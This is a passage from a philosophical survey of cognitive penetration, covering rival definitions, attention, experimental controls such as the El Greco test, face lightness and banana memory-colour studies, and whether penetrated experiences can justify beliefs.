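Brogaard and Gatzia (2017), in *Is Color Experience Cognitively Penetrable?*, object that this test fails to separate the influence of vision's own organising principles from the influence of what a person has come to believe as an adult. When one shape partly covers another, for example, the visual system fills in the hidden part by its own rules. A half-hidden figure surrounded by regular octagons still does not look like a regular octagon, although that would be the sensible guess. Brogaard and Gatzia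 allow that these principles might be implicit beliefs acquired through evolution or early development. But they deny that the principles' influence would be penetration, because the principles do not follow the standards of logic and probability that apply to reasoning.

Brogaard and Gatzia also suggest that the shape of a banana might cause memory to retrieve its usual colour. Retrieval would weakly reactivate the brain regions that originally processed the colour, and this activity would add to the signal from the eyes. A grey banana would then look slightly yellow. They concede that this would be a kind of penetration on the standard account. It would presumably also satisfy Macpherson's demand for an intelligible link, since the memory's content explains why the banana looks yellow and not red. If Brogaard and Gatzia are right to want a stricter definition, fitting content is not enough,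 and it also matters whether the content arrives through something like reasoning.

### Whether attention only selects

Macpherson holds fixed where a person attends because shifting attention seems much like moving one's eyes. Stokes reports that Fodor used this comparison to explain the duck-rabbit, a drawing that can look like either animal. A viewer who knows the trick can make the drawing flip by attending to different parts of it. The viewer's knowledge and goals affect what the viewer sees indirectly, by leading the viewer to shift attention.

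Psychologists distinguish overt attention, which involves moving the eyes or head, from covert attention, which does not. Everyone agrees that the effects of overt attention do not count as cognitive penetration. The dispute over covert attention started from Pylyshyn's view that attention operates either before early vision, by selecting its inputs, or after early vision, by selecting among its outputs. Critics answered that attention has effects throughout visual processing. Gross cites Marisa Carrasco's review of 25 years of research, which concluded that attention modulates early vision, including sensitivity to contrast and the ability to resolve fine detail. Pylyshyn had replied to earlier findings of this kind that a region of the brain need not correspond to a stage of a computation, but Gross thinks the later evidence makes this reply hard to sustain.

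Gross nonetheless agrees with Pylyshyn that these effects are not penetration, but for a different reason. Even if attention acts inside early vision, it does not meet the requirements of directness and coherence. Suppose Willy expects gold on the left of the stream and attends to the left. Everything there becomes clearer to him, whether or not it is gold. His expectation determines where he attends, but the visual processing that follows does not use the thought that gold is there.

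This argument is most convincing for attention to places. People can also attend to a feature, such as a colour, wherever it occurs. In Jenkin and Siegel (2015), *Cognitive Penetrability: Modularity, Epistemology, and Ethics*, someone who wants the bluest berries on a bush attends to their colour and ignores their size. Here the content of the desire helps explain which things stand out. On the looser reading of the semantic criterion, that might be enough for cognitive penetration, and anyone who denies this would have to rely on the requirement of directness. Macpherson's fixed conditions do not settle this case either, because they fix only the location of attention.

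Jenkin and Siegel point out that a person can attend only to what is there, which limits what attention can explain. If a berry picker wants fat berries and notices the fat ones first, attention may be the whole explanation. But if the berries look fatter to her than they are, or she sees berries where there are none, attention does not explain the error. Nor does it explain why a grey banana looks yellow, because there is no yellow in the input to select.

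Attention can alter how a thing looks as well as select which things a person notices. Abid's *Two Varieties of Cognitive Penetration* describes a demonstration by the psychologist Peter Tse, in which people kept their eyes on a dot and attended to one of several grey discs. All 16 participants reported that the disc they attended to looked darker, and that they could make another disc look darker by shifting their attention to it.

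Abid proposes two kinds of penetration instead of asking whether attention is penetration. In one, cognitive shifting, perception draws on the content of a belief and represents a thing as having different properties, which makes the experience better or worse as evidence. Abid imagines people who disagree about whether sailors once threw their gin bottles into a bay. They search the beach, and one of them, who thinks that no glass ever went into the water, sees frosted green objects as dull and unfrosted and concludes that they are plastic. If his belief caused them to look that way, it shifted his experience.

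In cognitive amplification, a belief makes some experiences more likely than others without supplying any content to perception. Gary Lupyan and Emily Ward found that people were more likely to detect a hidden picture of a pumpkin if they had just heard the word "pumpkin". Hearing the word did not make those who saw the picture any less justified in thinking that a pumpkin was there. Amplification misleads people when they generalise from what they noticed. Someone who notices every piece of glass on a beach and overlooks the plastic may identify each piece correctly but still be badly wrong about what the beach contains.

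Each of Abid's two kinds combines a claim about evidence with a claim about how information flows, and one claim could be true of a case when the other is false. With the darkened disc, for example, the experience might change for the worse even though perception has borrowed no content from a belief. Abid allows that there may be a third kind but doubts that the disc belongs to it, because people may be able to attend to a place without using any concept, in which case nothing cognitive has influenced the experience. Abid also leaves open whether shifting ever happens. If it does not, most of the disagreement about attention is about whether to call amplification "penetration".

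In his 2014 paper, Tucker counted the child's attention to signs of an Easter egg as penetration. But in his later chapter, he calls influence through covert attention "covert selection" and says its relation to penetration is unclear, because philosophers and psychologists disagree about what covert attention is. Christopher Mole considers covert selection one variety of penetration. Alan Allport thinks attention is something a whole person does, so attending without moving one's eyes is an action much like looking.

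Tucker asks which standards apply to covert selection. If it resembles inference, we can criticise it as we criticise a hasty generalisation. If it resembles action, we also have to consider its benefits and drawbacks. In his example, a mechanism controls whether a signal is processed further, and further processing makes a person see snakes that aren't there slightly more often. This lowers the reliability of her experience, but it may be worth it if she also misses fewer dangerous snakes. Tucker concludes that, on either view, covert selection raises no problem about evidence that penetration or biased searching doesn't already raise. Whether attention counts as penetration may therefore matter little to someone whose interest in penetration is about evidence, as long as they apply the right standards to attention.

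### Definition by consequences

No definition is generally accepted. The disagreements Burnston (2021) lists include whether the influence must be direct and whether a causal relation is enough. In 2015, Stokes proposed to stop looking for the essence of penetration and to define it by the reasons people had for caring about it, of which he identified three.

The first is scientific observation. If two astronomers watch the same sunrise and each sees what his theory predicts, one a moving sun and the other a moving horizon, they cannot settle their dispute by looking at the sky. The second is perception's everyday role in giving us knowledge, which is in doubt if Jill's belief can produce the experience she takes to confirm it. The third is the architecture of the mind. Fodor and others hold that perceptual systems are modules, which means, among other things, that they process input without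 access to the rest of what a person knows or wants.

Stokes counts an influence of cognition on perception as penetration if it has consequences for at least one of these. He decides against requiring all three, since one can occur without the others. If a belief altered visual processing but had no bearing on any scientific theory, Fodor would be wrong about modules, but observation might still be neutral between theories. The consequences can also be good. A trained cartographer might see terrain where a student sees lines on paper, and this would improve the role of observation in science.

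On this definition, the coin experiment is evidence of penetration if the coins really looked larger, because what the children wanted would then have affected their evidence about size. The contents do not have to fit. Nor does the definition exclude learning merely for being slow. If the visual system retrains itself, as Fodor thought it did when people wore inverting lenses, there is no penetration, because no cognitive state causes the change. Attention is a harder case, which Stokes leaves open. If learning about pines changes what grabs a person's attention, perception is more responsive to knowledge than the traditional view allowed, so the consequences that define penetration might follow.

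Influences on where people look are a problem for Stokes's definition. Stokes says that overt shifts of attention do not have the relevant consequences, but some of them seem to. Jenkin and Siegel discuss experiments in the United States in which White participants often followed the gaze of White faces but not of Black faces, while Black participants followed both. Such an influence is compatible with Fodor's view that the visual system is closed to belief. But it affects what evidence people gather, and Tucker describes a familiar argument that a biased search can undermine the justification it produces. If that argument is sound, Stokes's definition includes cases that everyone wanted to exclude, unless he adds a condition on how the influence occurs. Abid's version has such a condition. It requires consequences both for evidence and for the separation of perception from cognition, and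 excludes any that are due to movement or to a change in what reaches the senses. It is only a sufficient condition, so it leaves open whether influences with only one of these consequences count as cognitive penetration.

A definition of this kind also limits what we can explain. If an influence counts as penetration because it weakens a person's evidence, we cannot then say that her evidence is weak because her experience was penetrated. Stokes can partly avoid this problem, because his definition also includes influences that matter only for the architecture of the mind, and influences with good consequences. The problem is more serious for Raftopoulos (2015). *Reframing the problem of cognitive penetrability* distinguishes intrinsic effects of cognition on perception from extrinsic ones, which are roughly those that reach perceptual processing from outside, for instance by directing attention.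 Intrinsic effects always count as penetration, but extrinsic effects count only if they undermine perception's role as evidence for belief. We therefore have to decide whether an extrinsic effect undermines that role before we can call it penetration, and calling it penetration tells us nothing more about the evidence.

Burnston (2017), in *A deflationary approach to the Cognitive Penetration debate*, returns to content but requires a tighter connection. He takes the question to be whether perceptual processing is systematically sensitive to the content of cognitive states. He thinks that thoughts are made of separate, language-like parts, while perception represents things along continuous dimensions, such as hue or the curve of an edge. The belief that hearts are red does not specify a shade, so it cannot determine how the visual system should alter the perceived colour of a heart.

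Burnston makes a similar argument about learning to tell pines from birches. Suppose a teacher tells a beginner to look for pointed leaves. She already knows what pointed things look like. If that is all she needs, she has nothing new to learn by looking. If she needs more, what she eventually learns to see goes beyond the instruction. Burnston concludes that, in either case, her belief about pointed leaves may have started the learning but did not supply what she learned.

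According to Burnston, beliefs make a wide range of experiences more or less likely. The invented numbers for Willy given earlier would fit this description. With the scene and his gaze fixed, his desire made pebbles somewhat more likely to look like gold, without determining how any particular pebble would look. Tucker counts this as penetration. Burnston accepts that people may call it that, but doubts that such a diffuse influence has the consequences that made the subject seem important. His argument from the form of the influence is less conclusive than it looks. A belief that hearts are red might push the experience of a heart towards red without settling how far, and even a diffuse push like this could regularly mislead a person if it always favoured what she already believed.

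### Six cases and five definitions

The table applies five of these definitions to six cases, assuming that each effect really occurs and is a change in experience. The first two columns of verdicts use Tucker's 2014 definition and Stokes's 2013 definition. "Fixed input" means Macpherson's full test, including the intelligible link between contents, and "Consequences" means Stokes's 2015 proposal. The pines case concerns the learner's current ability, not the wish that first led her into the woods. Advocates of the semantic criterion can dismiss this case by arguing that her visual system changed independently of her beliefs.

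| Case | Internal chain | Internal and mental | Semantic criterion | Fixed input | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A desire for cake makes someone turn to look at a shop window | No | No | No | No | Disputed |
| Worry about an exam brings on a migraine with flashing lights | Yes | Depends on whether every link is mental | No | No | Probably not |
| An unripe banana looks yellow to someone who believes it is yellow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
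| Coins look larger to children because they value money | Yes | Yes | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| An expectation moves someone's attention to the left while her eyes stay still | Yes | Unclear | No | No | Open |
| Pines look different to someone who has learned to recognise them | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Probably | Open |

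## How experiments separate changed perception from other effects

The verdicts in this table depend on the assumption that the banana, the coins and the pines really looked different to people. Experimenters can't observe that directly. They record what people say, which sample people pick as a match, or how fast people press a key, and a belief can change any of these responses without changing how things look. For example, a hiker with a heavy pack may give a high estimate of a hill's slope because she thinks it must be steep, even though the hill looks the same to her as it would without the pack.

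The psychologists Firestone and Scholl (2016), in *Cognition does not affect perception*, counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of thought, desire, emotion or action on what people see. They argued that none provides compelling evidence of such an effect. Their claim is broader than Pylyshyn's because it concerns all of seeing, not only early vision. They attributed the results to six mistakes, which they called pitfalls, and illustrated each with experiments that exposed it.

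### Pitfalls and controls

A person may see something accurately and still misjudge it. Researchers had found that people who threw a heavy ball at a target estimated that it was farther away than people who threw a light one did. Woods and colleagues (2009) repeated the experiment with different instructions. They asked one group how far away the target visually appeared, and a second group how far away they felt it was, taking nonvisual factors into account. The heavy ball increased the estimates only in the second group. Similarly, people who threw darts badly tended to say that the target was small. When experimenters told people beforehand that the darts were faulty, their estimates of its size no longer depended on how well they threw.

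People in experiments also try to work out what the experimenter wants. Wearing a heavy backpack had seemed to make hills look steeper. Durgin and colleagues (2009) told people the backpack held monitoring equipment, and the effect disappeared. When they questioned participants afterwards, many had guessed the hypothesis, and only those people had given steeper estimates.

Emily Balcetis and Shana Cole, in a commentary printed with Firestone and Scholl's article, object that a cover story just gives participants something new to guess about. They prefer measures that make it hard for participants to work out which answer the experimenter wants. In one experiment by Balcetis and Dunning, people had to stand at a set distance from either chocolate or dog faeces. If chocolate looks closer than it is, people should stand farther away from it to compensate, but most of them would not expect an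 experimenter to want that. This design addresses the worry about guessing well, but chocolate and faeces also differ in shape and colour.

Visual differences between stimuli can also mislead experimenters. Levin and colleagues (2001) found that people searched more efficiently for a drawing of an animal when the drawings around it showed artefacts, suggesting that vision sorts things by category at a very early stage. They then noticed that their drawings of animals, such as snakes and fish, had more curves than their drawings of artefacts, such as chairs and briefcases. Further experiments showed that this difference was enough to explain the result.

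Recognising something takes memory as well as sight. Gantman and Van Bavel flashed strings of letters for 40 to 60 milliseconds and asked whether each was a word. People did better with moral words, such as "illegal", than with others, such as "limited". But moral words are related to one another, so seeing "crime" might make "guilty" easier to retrieve from memory. Firestone and Scholl repeated the experiment with words about clothing and then transport, and found a similar advantage each time. Memory may also have contributed to the coin effect, which later researchers could reproduce only when people judged the coins from memory.

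Attention can change what people see without changing how vision works. Viewers can make a Necker cube, a line drawing of a transparent cube, flip much like the duck-rabbit, and experiments showed that the flip depends on which corner they attend to. Experimenters can test for this by occupying viewers' attention with a second task, or by directing it while the viewers' intention stays the same. In a golfing task, for example, people who putted well judged the hole to be larger, but not when experimenters hid the hole at the moment of the stroke. Firestone and Scholl admit they have fewer case studies of attention than of the other pitfalls.

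What these controls show depends partly on the definition of penetration. If throwing a heavy ball changes only people's judgements of distance, that may still be penetration in Tucker's wide sense. If good putting makes the hole look larger by drawing attention to it, philosophers who think penetration can work through covert attention can accept that explanation and still call the effect penetration.

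### The El Greco control

The remaining pitfall is to look only for effects that penetration would produce, and never for effects it would rule out. Firestone and Scholl's remedy takes its name from the painter El Greco, whose figures are oddly elongated. Some people once attributed this to an astigmatism that made the world look stretched to him, which can't be the explanation because his canvas would have looked stretched too. He would have had to paint a figure in normal proportions to make it look like the person in front of him.

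Firestone and Scholl applied this reasoning in the experiments of *"Top-Down" Effects Where None Should Be Found* (2014). Stefanucci and Geuss had reported that a doorway-like gap between two poles looks narrower to people holding a wide rod across their bodies, supposedly because the rod makes the gap harder to pass through. Participants in that study matched the gap's width by telling an experimenter how far to extend a measuring tape. Firestone and Scholl first obtained the same result with a tape, then replaced the tape with a second pair of poles. Collier and Lawson (2018) describe this second gap as perpendicular to the first but otherwise identical.

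Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gap is 100 centimetres wide and that holding the rod makes every gap look 10 per cent narrower. The gap then looks 90 centimetres wide. The tape measure isn't a gap to walk through, so its length looks accurate, and the participant stops the experimenter at 90 centimetres. With the second gap, she stops the experimenter when that gap also looks 90 centimetres wide, which happens when it is really 100 centimetres wide. The distortions cancel, so the rod should make no difference to her answer.

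In the experiment, people holding the rod still chose a narrower gap, so a change in how gaps looked could not explain the result. Firestone (2019) reports a likelier cause in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"*. The effect disappeared when participants heard that the rod was there to help them keep their balance, like a tightrope walker's.

The other experiment tested a finding by Banerjee and colleagues that people who recalled an unethical act rated the room as darker than people who recalled an ethical one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A New Look at Perception (Thank you, El Greco)*, the original rating scale ran from 1 to 7, and Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with seven patches of grey. If guilt darkens the room, it should darken the patches as well, so the choice of patch should not change. People who had recalled an unethical act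 nevertheless picked darker patches. If guilt did make rooms look darker, this would be penetration on the causal definition but not on the stricter reading of the semantic criterion, since having behaved badly is no reason to think a room is dim.

In this control, the effect appeared in conditions where a change in experience could not have produced it. That is an advantage over most other controls, which test whether an effect disappears, because an experiment that finds no effect may simply have been too small to detect it.

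However, the distortions cancel completely only if they are equal. If the rod made the first gap look 10 per cent narrower and the second only 6 per cent narrower, the participant would stop when 0.94*x* = 90, at about 96 centimetres. A small effect would remain even though it came entirely from perception. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect's size with and without the control, and ask whether the belief would affect both objects in the same way.

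Finley (2022), in *A defense of cognitive penetration and the face-race lightness illusion*, uses this point to defend a well-known 1965 experiment by Delk and Fillenbaum. They cut shapes out of orange paper and asked people to adjust the colour of the background until it matched. People chose a redder background for hearts and apples than for ovals. The philosopher Edouard Machery objected that if the belief that hearts are red made the orange paper look redder, it should have made the background look redder too. Finley replies that the belief concerns hearts, and the background was not heart-shaped. A fair version of the El Greco test would put a small shape associated with red, such as an apple, on a large one, such as a heart.

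### The lightness of faces

Finley's main concern is a study by Levin and Banaji (2006), to which this reply does not apply so easily. They made a Black face and a White face, each a blend of 16 faces, and gave the two images the same average luminance (a measure of the light they send to the eye). The Black face still looks darker, as anyone can see by looking at the pictures. Firestone and Scholl think hardly any other reported effect of thought on vision can be noticed this way.

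In the first experiment, people adjusted one face until it was as light as another. When the two faces were of different races, people judged the Black faces to be 4.35 grey levels darker. But they also showed a difference of 1.55 levels when matching a face to a copy of itself, where any change in appearance should have cancelled out. Firestone and Scholl take this as a sign that the effect is not perceptual. Finley answers that this 1.55-level difference explains only part of the result, leaving 2.8 levels, or about two thirds. Subtracting it this way is valid only if the bias was equally strong in both kinds of trial. A bias in judgement might well be stronger when a Black face and a White face appear side by side, because the contrast draws attention to race.

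Firestone and Scholl's other objection is that the two images differ in more than race. The Black face seems to have light shining on it and has a darker jawline, while the White face has darker eyes. Such features can affect how light a surface looks even when average luminance is equal. Firestone and Scholl blurred the pictures to hide the faces' race while keeping many of these differences. Most people then said the two faces were of the same race. Among those who said this and met the researchers' other criteria, 72 per cent still said the image made from the Black face was darker or the one made from the White face was lighter.

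Baker and Levin repeated the test but asked people to choose which blurred face was Black and which was White, instead of asking whether the races differed. On this measure, 80.2 per cent could detect race, and only they showed a significant lightness effect. Finley concludes that race was probably responsible for the effect after all. But seeing a difference in lightness could also help people detect race, because someone who sees one blur as darker, for whatever reason, has an obvious clue about which face to call Black.

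Another of Levin and Banaji's experiments avoids the problem of differing images by using the same image throughout. They showed people a face with a mixture of Black and White features, labelled it "Black" on some trials and "White" on others, and asked them to match a grey rectangle to it. People chose a darker grey when the face was labelled "Black", and only the label could have made the difference. However, Levin and Banaji had told participants beforehand that they were studying how light or dark faces look depending on race, so the expected answer was easy to guess.

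Finley doubts that guessing or judgement can explain results from matching tasks, because people who saw the face accurately and then chose too dark a grey would see the mismatch. Stokes defended the coin experiment in the same way. But the people holding the rod were also matching one visible thing to another, and they accepted a mismatch that perception could not explain. This argument is stronger when the two things touch, as Delk and Fillenbaum's hearts and background did, because a difference in colour is then easier to see.

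In Levin and Banaji's last experiment, people had to say as quickly as possible whether two faces were of the same race, and were not asked about lightness. They were slower to say "different" when the faces matched in apparent lightness than when they matched in actual luminance. It is hard to see how a wish to please the experimenter would produce this pattern, so the experiment is good evidence that faces of equal luminance really looked different in lightness. It is weaker evidence that race was the cause, because the pairs again had a Black face and a White face, and other features of the images might have made one look darker.

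The labelled face therefore rules out differences between images but not guessing, and the reverse is true of the speeded test. A speeded test on one ambiguous face with changing labels, given to people who did not know its purpose, would be more convincing than either. If the race category did change how light the faces looked, that would be penetration on both definitions, because the route would be internal and the belief that Black faces are darker makes sense of a face looking darker. If shine and shadow in the pictures were responsible, the effect would not count as penetration on either definition, because its cause would be in the input.

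### The colour of a grey banana

The evidence on remembered colour is more extensive. In *Memory modulates color appearance* (2006), Hansen, Olkkonen and colleagues showed 14 observers photographs of seven fruits on a grey screen and had them adjust the colours until each fruit looked grey. The observers made the banana slightly blue, as if to cancel a yellow that was not in the picture. For plain discs and patches of random noise, which have no typical colour, their settings did not differ significantly from neutral grey.

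To calculate the size of the effect, the researchers measured how far an observer had adjusted a fruit past the grey of the control patches, away from its typical colour, and divided this by the distance between the control setting and the typical colour. The effect averaged 8.23 per cent, ranging from 4 to 13 per cent across the fruits, and all 14 observers showed an effect in the expected direction. A later study found an effect of 22 per cent for photographs of bananas.

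Valenti and Firestone (2019), in *Finding the "odd one out"*, think these numbers are suspiciously large. At 22 per cent, a grey photograph of a banana should look plainly yellowish, but to most people it looks grey. They suggest that observers who want to remove every trace of yellow may overshoot into blue to be safe. Finley replies that knowledge has most influence when the input is ambiguous, and that someone who has just read that a picture is grey is no longer in doubt. Finley also argues that penetration is hard to notice, because people expect bananas to be yellow and will not be surprised if they look a little yellower than they are. This may explain why nobody notices the effect, but it is not evidence that the effect exists.

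Valenti and Firestone tested this with a task that did not require people to name colours. Earlier work had found a shade of blue at which people tended to call a banana grey, and to prefer it to a truly grey banana. Valenti and Firestone showed people this bluish banana beside a disc of the same blue and a grey disc, and asked which of the three differed in colour from the other two. If the bluish banana looks grey, it should match the grey disc, and the bluish disc should stand out. If people see the colours as they are, the grey disc should stand out.

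They recruited 220 people online and analysed the answers of the 148 who passed an attention check and responded consistently. Of these, 68.9 per cent chose the grey disc and 1.4 per cent the bluish disc. The other 29.7 per cent chose the banana, perhaps because they could not tell the colours apart and picked the odd shape. In a second experiment, 250 new people also had to remember where the bananas had been, to ensure they had noticed them. This time, 73.9 per cent chose the grey disc and 2.5 per cent the bluish disc.

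A weaker effect of memory on perceived colour would not explain these results. If memory shifted the bluish banana only halfway to grey, people should have chosen the two discs about equally often. The images came from the earlier work in which people had called the bluish banana grey, so the main difference was the question. This suggests that knowing about bananas affects what people are willing to call "grey" more than it affects how a banana looks.

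Metzger, Valsecchi and Toscani (2026), in *Enhanced memory colour in peripheral vision*, provide some of the best recent evidence on both sides. They reasoned that memory should matter more away from the centre of gaze, where colour vision is poor. In their model, the colour a person sees is a weighted average of the colour signalled by the eyes and the typical colour stored in memory. The weight on memory is *s*/(*s* + *p*), where *s* is the variance, or unreliability, of the signal and *p* is the variance of the stored colour. With invented values of *s* = 2 and *p* = 23, the weight is 8 per cent. If the signal becomes three times as variable (*s* = 6), the weight rises to about 21 per cent.

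In the first experiment, 12 people adjusted six fruits and vegetables until they looked grey, using much the same method as Hansen and colleagues. An eye-tracker ensured that they saw each object either at the centre of gaze or 10 degrees to the side. The effect was positive at the side but around zero or negative at the centre. A second experiment with five people gave the same pattern. In a third, 20 people compared a central and a peripheral version of the same object. They were more likely to judge the peripheral one grey when its colour had shifted away from the object's typical colour.

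The samples are small, and the third experiment excluded more people for failing attention checks (25) than it kept. Still, the results at the centre of gaze count against the original claim that a banana appears yellower than it is when someone looks directly at it. The results at the side are better evidence of penetration than the earlier adjustments, because a general strategy of avoiding yellow would apply to both versions of a banana and so would not by itself explain why the two differed. But people who can hardly make out a colour may rely more on what they know when they decide how to answer. The weighted average fits the results whether vision computes it or people reach it by a later judgement.

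Suppose that bananas at the edge of vision do look yellower. On the causal definition, this is penetration if the stored colour is a cognitive state. The semantic criterion also requires the content to fit, which it does, since the experience shifts towards the stored colour. On either definition, it matters whether the source is a belief about bananas or an association between shape and colour learned within the visual system. Valenti and Firestone mention evidence for each. Blurring a picture of a fruit weakened the effect even when people still knew what the fruit was, which suggests an association with shape. But a plain round tin seemed tinged with blue once it carried the logo of Nivea, a skin cream sold in dark blue tins, and roundness alone could not explain that.

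### Signals in the visual cortex

Brain imaging might avoid the problem of relying on people's reports. Metzger and colleagues describe a study in which Bannert and Bartels (2013) showed people grey pictures of objects with typical colours. The researchers could predict an object's typical colour from the pattern of activity in the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive most signals from the eyes. Their analyses suggested that the colour information came from areas further along in visual processing, such as V4.

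This shows that information about an absent colour reaches an early visual area, but not that the pictures looked coloured or that the information came from a belief. In *Cognitive penetration and top-down modulation in visual perception*, Gatzia accepts that signals from higher areas affect every stage of visual processing, but distinguishes this from penetration because higher visual areas are not the perceiver's beliefs. For example, the inside of a hollow mask normally looks like a face that bulges outwards. People with schizophrenia are less prone to this illusion, and one imaging study linked the difference to weaker signals from higher areas. Normal vision therefore seems to depend on such signals, whatever the viewer believes about the mask.

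In another commentary on Firestone and Scholl, Diane Beck and John Clevenger say they think the brain evidence is stronger than this. When people search a video for either humans or vehicles, cells throughout much of the visual cortex become more responsive to whichever they are looking for. Beck and Clevenger argue that this is nothing like turning on a light, because a person's goal changes what the visual system does with its input. This would be penetration on the causal definition if it also changed what people experience and if the definition does not exclude attention. It comes closer to meeting the semantic criterion than a shift of attention from left to right, because the content of the goal explains which things the cells respond to more strongly.

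Firestone and Scholl respond to such evidence by pointing out that the visual cortex is also involved in imagery and recall. Someone who sees a grey banana might imagine a yellow one, and a scanner could detect that mental image. But in a third commentary, the philosopher Ned Block argues that imagery can itself alter what people see. He describes an experiment by Brockmole and colleagues in which twelve dots appeared in a grid of 25 squares and vanished, and up to five seconds later twelve others appeared. People had to find the one square that had held no dot. If they had at least a second and a half to form a mental image of the first dots and lay it over the second set, they remembered more than 90 per cent of the first dots.

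Block calls this a direct effect of cognition on perception that depends on specific content. It would count as penetration on the causal definition, because the whole process takes place inside the person, and it fits the looser reading of the semantic criterion, because the imagined dots appear where the person remembers them. Block suspects that imagery also explains why people see paper hearts as redder, but asks why anyone should care about penetration if it is only imagery. Forming the image is slow and takes effort, so one could exclude imagery from perception and keep the boundary between seeing and thinking. It also matters that people who deliberately picture a dot know they supplied it, while Jill doesn't know that the anger she sees in Jack's face comes from her.

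## Whether a penetrated experience can justify a belief

Jill doesn't know why Jack's face looks angry to her, so she has no obvious reason to distrust what she sees. Philosophers disagree about whether this entitles her to believe that he is angry. They can debate the question without better experiments, because a theory of justification also applies to imaginary cases. Siegel points out that a theory is open to objection if it is wrong about even one possible case.

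### The objection to dogmatism

The usual target is perceptual dogmatism, which Tucker defines as the view that if it perceptually seems to you that P, then you thereby have prima facie justification for P. Prima facie justification is justification you have unless something else you know or experience, called a defeater, counts against it. "Thereby" means that the seeming provides the justification by itself, so you don't first need evidence that your eyes are reliable.

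Siegel's *The Epistemic Impact of the Etiology of Experience* begins with an example that makes the view attractive. You want to know whether there is mustard in the fridge, so you open the door and see a half-empty jar. You now have an excellent reason to believe there is mustard, and it is hard to see what more you could need. Phenomenal conservatism, which Huemer defends, extends the view from perception to every kind of seeming, including memories and intuitions.

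The objection from Wishful Willy has four steps:

1. Willy's desire makes it perceptually seem to him that the pebble is gold.
2. If dogmatism is true, this seeming gives him prima facie justification for believing that the pebble is gold, whatever caused it.
3. But a seeming that comes from a desire for gold cannot give him even prima facie justification for this belief.
4. Dogmatism is therefore false.

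Step 3 rests on the intuition that Willy has no justification to begin with for believing that he sees gold. Tucker sometimes shares this intuition, although he is a dogmatist. Granting Willy some justification wouldn't mean that he ought to hold the belief, all things considered, because he presumably knows that he has no training in telling gold from fool's gold, and this is a defeater.

Siegel's case of Jill adds circularity, because Jill's belief that Jack is angry makes him look angry to her, and that look then strengthens her belief. The belief was groundless, and Jill ought to have suspended judgement. If dogmatism is true, she has gone from an unjustified belief to a justified one, even though Jack's actual expression contributed nothing. Siegel compares this to a gossip circle, in which Jill tells Jack something, he forgets who told him, and then tells it back to her. It would be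 silly for her to treat his report as much additional support for what she told him.

In a variant of the case, Jack has left Jill an angry note, so her belief is justified from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the note makes it 80 per cent likely that he is angry. To an ordinary observer, his face has a 90 per cent chance of looking angry if he is and a 10 per cent chance if he isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, an angry look should raise the observer's estimate from 80 per cent to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or about 97 per cent. But Jill's belief makes Jack look angry to her whatever his expression, so for her both chances are 100 per cent, and her estimate should stay at 80 per cent.

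Jill doesn't know that her chances differ from an ordinary observer's. Dogmatists can say that she is reasonable to move to 97 per cent, given everything she is aware of. Their opponents think that how strong the evidence from her experience actually is matters even if she can't tell. The gossip circle example doesn't settle the dispute, because Jill's mistake in believing Jack seems silly only while she can remember having told him. If she has forgotten, believing him seems quite reasonable.

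### Whether Willy merely has a defeater

Huemer and several other philosophers think that Willy and Jill seem unjustified only because we imagine them with defeaters. If we describe the case so that Willy clearly has none, they find nothing odd in calling him justified. McGrath, in *Phenomenal Conservatism and Cognitive Penetration*, agrees that this explains many ordinary cases of wishful thinking. Psychologists have found that people who want to reach a conclusion tend to search their memories less hard for evidence against it. Such a person has a defeater but has failed to bring it to mind.

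Siegel argues that no defeater of this kind will cover every case. Suppose Jill jumps to the conclusion that Jack is angry, then forgets she ever thought so, and the forgotten belief still makes him look angry. She can't discount an influence she doesn't know about. It would be too strict to require checking whenever an experience confirms what a person already believed. People expect to find chairs in a classroom, and seeing the chairs still justifies them in believing the chairs are there. Requiring checking only when a person suspects her beliefs have influenced her experience would also be too strict. Someone may remember how different eucalyptus trees looked before she learned to recognise them, and this shouldn't stop her from trusting her eyes now.

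Huemer accepts that some cases contain no defeater and says that the belief is then justified. In his essay *Evidence Is Seemings*, based on a 2024 book chapter, he compares penetration to a false diary entry. A man stroking a dog irrationally believes that it is a black cat, and writes in his diary that he is stroking a black cat. Ten years later, having forgotten the episode, he reads the entry and believes it. Huemer thinks this later belief is perfectly rational because the man's present evidence supports it, and the irrational belief that led to the entry is irrelevant.

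In an earlier argument, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Huemer imagines a man who looks into a fridge and seems to see a box of eggs and a gun. Only his experience of the gun comes from cognitive penetration, but he can't tell the difference. Huemer finds it obviously irrational for the man to believe the eggs are there and refuse to believe the gun is, since he could give no reason for treating them differently.

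The fridge example shows that the man would be inconsistent if he accepted one and rejected the other, but not that he is justified in accepting both. Consistency can also require people to draw conclusions from beliefs they should never have held. The diary example is a better argument, but it depends on an experience being like a document a person comes across. If an experience can instead be something like a conclusion the person has reached, its history may matter as a conclusion's history does.

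Tucker and Huemer also suggest that the history of a seeming affects whether a person knows something, not whether she is justified in believing it. Markie replies with an example of two prospectors whom a demon has deceived about everything around them. One has an expert's skills, and the other sees gold because he craves it. Neither knows anything about gold nuggets in front of him, yet the second still seems worse off. Tucker answers that the second man is to blame for his experience but is still justified. He imagines someone who begs a demon to deceive him and erase his memory of asking. This man is to blame for his illusions, but once they begin, he seems as reasonable in trusting his senses as any other victim.

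More recent work questions on other grounds whether seemings justify beliefs. Kevin McCain and Luca Moretti argue that phenomenal conservatism runs into trouble with scepticism once people reflect on having seemings, and that their own theory, phenomenal explanationism, avoids this problem. McAllister (2024), in *Seeming and reflective awareness*, denies that their theory has this advantage, while *Reflective Awareness, Phenomenal Conservatism, and Phenomenal Explanationism* (2025) presents a new argument against phenomenal conservatism. The problem with reflection would affect an expert prospector as much as Willy, so it gives no reason to treat them differently.

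### Tucker's reply

Tucker (2014) argues that very few philosophers are in a position to make the objection, because their own theories have the same problem or a worse one. He does not try to show that the objection fails. He tests these theories with principles he calls "filter failures", each of which specifies something a good theory would keep out.

Filter Failure 1 is the principle that a theory is false if it allows a desire-manipulated seeming to be part of what justification consists in. A seeming is desire-manipulated if a desire has penetrated it in a way that intuitively stops it from justifying a belief. Dogmatism fails this test, and so do two of its main rivals. Entitlement conservatives hold that perceptual justification consists of a seeming and a default right to dismiss sceptical possibilities, such as being a brain in a vat. Experiential coherentists hold that it consists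 of an experience and a good fit among the person's beliefs. Willy has the default right, and we can describe him so that his beliefs fit together well, so on both theories his seeming helps to justify his belief.

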